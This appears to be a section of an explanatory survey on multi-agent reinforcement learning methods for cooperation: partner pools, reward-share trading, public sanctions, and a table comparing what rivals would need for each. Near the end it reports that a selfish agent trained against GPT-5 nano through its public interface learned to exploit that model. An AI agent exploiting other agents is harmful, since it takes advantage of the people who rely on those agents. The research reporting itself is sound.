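The mix of partners in the training pool seems to matter more than an agent's ability to learn in context. Language models can learn in context, yet Piche and colleagues' models became greedy when they trained on their own reward against copies of themselves. Adding older copies as partners did not help, probably because old versions of one agent are too similar to force it to work out which partner it is facing.

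In these experiments, one research team assembled the pool and ran all the learners. Any developer could generate the fixed strategies, since each is five random numbers. The other half of the pool is harder to produce because it consists of agents that are still learning. A developer could use its own agents, but it is unclear whether agents from two separately built pools would cooperate. In Hanabi, success with training partners did not reliably predict success with strangers. A short list of numbers also can't describe every strategy in a real negotiation, so someone would have to decide which partners to include. An industry body could maintain a common pool, and developers could train their agents against it without revealing their rewards or models.

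### Trading shares of reward

Developers can also change each agent's rewards without changing the learning algorithm. Kölle and colleagues got selfish agents to cooperate by letting them trade lasting shares in each other's rewards, in blocks of either 50% or 10%.

With their payoffs, the same calculation as for the loading yard shows that cooperating is always better if each agent keeps less than 2/3 of its own reward. One 50% trade is therefore enough, while agents that trade in 10% blocks need four.

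When agents traded in 50% blocks, they drifted towards mutual defection before they found the benefit of trading. With 10% blocks, they ended up keeping about 40% of their own reward, less than the calculation requires.

Kölle and colleagues also tried a small version of Clean Up, where one agent started beside the river and the other beside the apples. Without sharing, neither could earn much. In the trading version, each agent proposed at the start what percentage of its own reward to keep, and the higher proposal applied to both, so either agent could refuse to share. The agents learned to divide the work, with one cleaning and the other picking apples, but it is unclear whether their reward had stabilised by the end of training.

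This method requires rewards that the parties can measure and transfer, and someone to record and enforce the trades, but it doesn't require access to anyone's model. In the experiments, the program recorded and enforced the trades automatically. For companies whose agents earn money, an ordinary revenue-sharing contract could do the same. But two competing shops with shares in each other's profits would have less reason to undercut each other, so such a contract could harm their customers.

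### Learning norms from public sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues keep rewards private but make punishments public. Their agents can "zap" one another. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes it from play for a while. Whenever one agent has a chance to zap another, all the agents learn whether it did and what it saw just before.

Each agent trains its own classifier on these records to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent gets a small bonus for zapping when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty for zapping when it does not. Otherwise, each agent learns independently from its own reward, with its own network.

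In one test, 16 agents could plant red, green or blue berries, which grew faster the more common their colour was. Half of the agents got double reward from red berries and the other half from green. They all gained from settling on one colour but disagreed about which, and each preferred eating to planting. In the other test, apples grew only if agents concentrated on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution.

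Agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more in both environments, over 20 runs in the first and 10 in the second. They zapped each other as often as before in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the improvement came from a change in whom they punished. When agents could learn only from sanctions they had observed themselves, they did better than ordinary independent learners, but not as well as with public records.

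The norms were sometimes bad. In some runs the group settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because early chance behaviour had favoured blue and punishment then reinforced it. The method can settle a disagreement without explicit bargaining over weights, but it does not guarantee a result the parties would have accepted. The classifiers also had to stop learning partway through training, or the gains soon faded.

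Each entry in a public record of sanctions reveals what the punishing agent saw, which for a self-driving car could mean camera footage. Developers also have to build in the motive to punish, and a selfish developer could leave it out and leave enforcement to other companies' agents.

### What rivals could use today

The table shows what each method requires from the other parties in the form its researchers tested.

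| Method | Parameters | Rewards | Actions | Partner pool | Enforcement body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| LOLA with an estimated partner | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| M-FOS | Only in matrix games | No | Seen in play | Learners it can restart | Suggested, against extortion |
| Advantage Alignment | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| In-context inference | No | No | Seen in play | Yes | No |
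| Reward shares | No | Yes, and transferable | Seen in play | No | Yes, for the trades |
| Public sanctions | No | No | Sanctions and their context | No | No, but a public record |

Rivals are unlikely to use LOLA because it requires access to each other's parameters and rewards, which they most want to protect. Reward sharing is already practical where the reward is money and a court can enforce a contract to share it. Public sanctions would suit platforms that already collect reviews or complaints, if they could remove private data from the records.

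The most promising options for rivals are those a developer can carry out alone. Advantage Alignment needs the partner's rewards during training, but the partner can be a copy in the developer's own simulator, with rewards like those a rival's agent probably has. Piche and colleagues trained agents against versions of themselves, and the finished agents still led a new selfish learner to cooperate. A developer could also build its own mixed pool of agents, though the evidence for that method comes from a single simple game. Both approaches depend on agents meeting repeatedly and recognising each other, so they help little when two assistants arrange a single sale.

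Developers can also train an agent against a rival's model without the rival's consent. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish agent against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano through its public interface, and in the one run they could carry out, the agent learned to exploit the model. A company whose agent always cooperates is vulnerable to this, so it has a selfish reason to build one that cooperates only with agents that cooperate in return.
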